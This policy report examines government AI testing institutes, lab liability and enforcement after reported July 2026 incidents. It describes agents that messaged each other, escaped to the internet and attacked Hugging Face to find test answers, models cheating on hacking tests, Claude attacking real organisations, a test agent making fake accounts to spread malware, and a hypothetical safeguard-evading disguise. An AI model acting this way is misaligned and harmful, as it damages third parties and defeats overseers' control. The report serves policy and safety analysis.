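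Trust also failed to protect UK AISI in September, when the obstacle was another government. In June, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, had observed that companies were deciding case by case who could use their best models, and that Washington had great power over those companies. Washington had just used export controls to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. After the Mythos 5.1 episode, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, concluded that any British AI strategy relying on UK AISI for more than another two years was "unserious". That seems too pessimistic after the October reversal, but policy could change again just as suddenly.

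By the institute's first anniversary, the government planned to give it a basis in law, which the institute expected to bring more "power and independence". But in September 2026 companies were still giving it access to models voluntarily. A legal right to test frontier models before their release in Britain, without any power to fine, might preserve most of the trust between the institute and companies, and stop a company from shutting it out after a critical report. That right would not necessarily have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was offering the model only to organisations in the United States, so a British law about products released in Britain might not have applied to it, and a broader law would have forced the company to disobey one of the two governments.

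## Who could act against a lab whose model was tested

The government institutes that test frontier models cannot fine a company, so another authority would have to impose any punishment. Because that authority did not run the tests, it would have no earlier misjudgement of its own to hide, but it might not know what the testers found.

### Authorities and penalties

No single body in the United States or Britain polices frontier models. These are some of the authorities that could act against the companies that make them:

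| Authority | What it could punish | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Usually no fine for a first offence; over $50,000 per breach of a specific rule or order | Yes |
| California attorney general | Breaches of the state's frontier AI law, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York attorney general | Breaches of the state's RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
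| Florida attorney general | Deceptive business practices | $10,000 per violation | Yes |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Misleading consumers | 10% of worldwide turnover | Since April 2025 |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Failing to protect users of online services from illegal content | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | Since March 2025 |
| UK Information Commissioner | Misusing personal data | 4% of worldwide turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher | Yes |

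A 2024 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule forbids businesses to falsely imply that a government body endorses them. A lab that presented a CAISI test as a seal of approval could therefore be fined for that claim. British consumer law has a similar ban. But the FTC's interest in AI cases depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

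California's SB 53 is the main American law written for frontier models. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It also bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York will require reports within 72 hours, and Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

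The American penalties are small for a company with $30 billion in annual sales. The EU could fine it up to 3% of those sales, or $900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting the government check their claims. Since working on the guide, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. California therefore faces the same risk as the testing institutes that officials and labs will share an outlook.

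Britain does not seem to have an equivalent law. Its sector regulators can act more easily against the businesses that use a model than against the lab that made it. If a bank's AI gave customers bad advice, for example, the FCA would hold the bank responsible.

### How labs describe government tests

Companies mention government tests mainly in launch posts and in system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it wrote that it had given the model to UK AISI for "pre-deployment safety evaluation" and that the institute had finished its tests. It did not say what the institute found. Anthropic did not claim that the institute had approved the model, but it mentioned the tests in a passage about its commitment to safety, where many readers would assume the model had done well.

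Anthropic's announcement of an upgraded version that October mentioned "joint pre-deployment testing" by the British and American institutes, then gave the company's own conclusion that its existing safety standard was still appropriate. A hurried reader may attribute that conclusion to the two governments, although close reading shows it is Anthropic's.

OpenAI titled a September 2025 post "Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems". The title goes further than the other two examples by suggesting that the tests made the products safer. But the post supports this by describing faults the testers found and how OpenAI fixed them, so it is the most informative of the three.

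Such statements are no longer purely voluntary. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the role of any outside evaluators in their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), so a developer may mention CAISI in a system card for legal reasons. These disclosures would be more useful if the law also required companies to list any serious weakness the evaluators found and the company had not fixed.

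No lab seems to have used a government test as a defence in a public court filing so far.

### What a test is worth in court

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets injured people sue a lab for breaching it. Most would have to claim negligence and show that the lab failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, as the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains. A lab could cite a government test as evidence that it took care. But if the testers found the same weakness that later caused the harm, the lab could not credibly call the harm unforeseeable.

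A warning might also matter in a criminal case. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the present law when AI agents hack without a human's instruction. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thought that after several such hacks a company could no longer claim it was unaware that its models might do this. A tester's letter about the company's own model would support that argument better than news about a competitor's model.

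A test could also change the size of a penalty. SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation, so a lab that promptly fixed what testers found would have grounds to ask for a smaller penalty. Florida's $10,000 penalty is for wilful violations, and evidence that a lab ignored a tester's warning could help the state prove that a violation was wilful.

### Bills that would protect participants

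A statutory safe harbour would protect a lab more reliably, because a court would not have to weigh the test against other evidence. Texas has had a limited one since January 2026. It lets a company escape liability for some violations that it discovers through testing, including tests in which people try to make the system misbehave. But the Texas law mainly covers AI built or used for a harmful purpose, so it would rarely help a frontier lab.

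Three bills in Congress would go further:

- The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply to the White House's science office for temporary waivers of federal rules.
- The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, introduced in July 2025, would let financial firms test AI products under an alternative compliance plan agreed with their regulator.
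- The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish technical details about it.

None of the three bills seems to have become law by early December 2026, and any that have not passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse. In *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services, Fintech, and AI*, a fact sheet for Public Citizen, Skerry opposes the financial services bill, largely for the reasons Hilary Allen gives against sandboxes.

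The first two bills reward companies for entering a sandbox, and the third rewards them for disclosure. None specifically rewards a lab for giving its model to CAISI. A bill that did should make the reward depend on what the lab does with the results. If taking the test were enough, a lab that failed and changed nothing would get the same protection as one that fixed every fault.

### Had governments tested the models behind the July breaches?

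In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests of hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach by OpenAI's models mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. When agents running on that model got stuck on very hard tasks, they left messages for each other on an internal server, found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

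Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding led the company to tell Claude it had no internet access, when an outside testing company's system was connected. Claude attacked real organisations, mostly believing they were part of the exercise. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure.

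UK AISI probably tested Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, since Mythos 5.1 was reportedly the first major model that a company kept from it before launch. Testing before release does not normally cover models that a company has no plans to release, such as the two research models. SB 53 partly covers this gap by requiring large developers to regularly send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, though the companies do these assessments themselves.

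UK AISI had seen similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, the institute reported in July that all five frontier models it had tested tried to cheat in its hacking tests, at rates of 8% to 14%. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than its intended target in about half of the runs in which it cheated.

An investigator would want to know when OpenAI learned of the cheating. The company rebuilt the affected server and resumed its hacking tests in early July, just before the attack on Hugging Face. If UK AISI had described the cheating to OpenAI by then, the company had a specific reason to check that its models could not reach outside systems. If the warning came later, it would show only that the institute was looking for the right problem. No authority seems to have publicly asked for the date.

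### Who acted on the breaches

State attorneys general moved quickly. On 3 August, Iowa's Brenna Bird announced that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). The states complained that the company had failed to confirm that its testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026)).

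Alabama then opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law, and it issued a subpoena, a legal demand for documents (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation into the OpenAI breach. At the end of September, he said his team was "looking very closely" at both companies (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). A private lawsuit asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls it meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

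None of the state officials had tested the models. This fits the idea that an authority acts more readily when it did not give the advice, but the breaches were also front-page news, which makes any authority quicker to act. The FTC does not seem to have announced a case. Rozen reported that the White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about its voluntary hacking tests on 4 August, five days after the company's disclosure.

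California's new AI law, SB 53, did not help much. A state official told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this was because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

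The exclusion is narrower than that suggests. It covers models that deceive their developer during a test designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was testing for hacking skill. The state may still have been right, because nobody was physically hurt and deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A California Assembly committee summarised a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI once opposed the law but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

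OpenAI also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reported that the groups agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their access covered 18 days from 26 June, although an OpenAI team had noticed irregular activity in May. Outside researchers who need permission may have to accept such limits, but an attorney general with a subpoena does not, which is a good reason to have both kinds of investigation.

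### The tester's own accident

UK AISI had its own accident that July. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, an agent in one of the institute's tests researched a volunteer who maintained a public software project, created fake accounts to make the code it proposed look popular, and tried to get real people to run malicious software. The institute noticed suspicious internet traffic on 28 July, contained the problem within about an hour of the alert, and published a report a week later.

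Unlike in OpenAI's breach, the agent did not escape, since UK AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Still, a lab accused of negligence might point out that government experts had also failed to foresee what an agent would do. Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what other competent people do. British officials might then find it awkward to testify against the lab, even though they had never approved its model.

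The institute also published a report on an embarrassing failure within days, which suggests it might be equally open about a test in which it had missed something. However, it had already told GitHub, the website where the agent was active, so it could not have expected to keep the matter entirely private.

### The October suits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI in their state courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want penalties, damages and changes to the product, and some also want to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show that those models share human values.

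Florida sued OpenAI in June. Among other things, the state wants a court to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

A government test could matter to one of the states' allegations. The eight states say OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI could answer that it gives its models to government experts before release. It has not publicly made that argument, and the states do not seem to have mentioned government tests. OpenAI responded publicly that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

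For most of the alleged harms, the tests would be a weak defence. A model can do well on the institutes' tests of weapons and hacking and still encourage a lonely teenager's delusions. The tests are more relevant to the states' complaint about agents that hack other companies. But if OpenAI cited them in response, the states could demand the full results, including whatever UK AISI told it about GPT-5.6 Sol, so a cautious defence lawyer might prefer not to mention the tests.

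The suits show that government testing does not deter other authorities from suing a lab, but they cannot show whether it would deter the testers, who have no power to sue. Most attorneys general are elected, and suing an AI company over harm to children is popular, so they might be less eager to bring a case that attracted no publicity.

### A weakness that the lab only partly fixes

Suppose UK AISI tests an unreleased American model in March. It finds that one way of disguising forbidden hacking requests gets 60 out of 100 past the safeguards. The lab adds a filter, and in its own retest only five get through. The institute has no time to check that result. In April the lab launches the model and truthfully writes in its system card that it strengthened its safeguards with UK AISI's help. In June a criminal rewords the disguise and uses the model to shut down an American hospital's computers,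 and two patients die.

The lab and UK AISI know what the institute found in March. CAISI may know too, since the two institutes have shared results before. The patients' families and the state's attorney general know only what is in the system card.

California's Office of Emergency Services might not hear about the March finding. Two deaths fall far short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, and the lab could argue that it did not lose control of the model, because the model did what its user asked. Even if the lab had to report the incident, the report would mainly cover what happened, when, and whether a frontier model was involved, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The state could pass that report to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require federal testers to send their findings to California.

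CAISI's staff could not freely tell the attorney general what they found. A federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and details of how a safeguard works might count as trade secrets. Commerce Department rules also generally require employees to get permission before they testify in other people's lawsuits. UK AISI's staff work for a foreign government, so an American court would struggle to make them testify. UK AISI could volunteer the finding, but it might then lose access to the lab's next model.

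The finding is easiest to get from the lab. An attorney general can subpoena it, and the families can demand it once they sue, but they have to know what to look for. The lab may have mentioned UK AISI in the system card to reassure customers, but investigators can also learn from that mention that a test report exists.

The lab would have to admit that its retest used only the original disguise, while the attorney general would have nothing to admit. UK AISI might also have something to admit, depending on what it told the lab. If it warned in writing that a reworded disguise might still work, its records would embarrass only the lab. If it said the new filter looked adequate, the records would show its own mistake, and officials could withhold them by citing confidentiality. In this arrangement, an adviser reluctant to sanction a lab would withhold evidence, which would be even harder to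 detect than a decision not to sue.

Governments could require the institutes to share relevant findings with enforcers after a death or a serious breach, but labs might then become less frank with testers or stop volunteering their models. American aviation law offers a possible compromise. People suing for damages after a crash cannot use the safety board's conclusions about the cause as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered. An AI institute could likewise hand over facts without giving an opinion on who was to blame or explaining how to repeat the attack. In the hospital case, it would need to disclose only what it found in March, what it told the lab, and that it never tested the repair.
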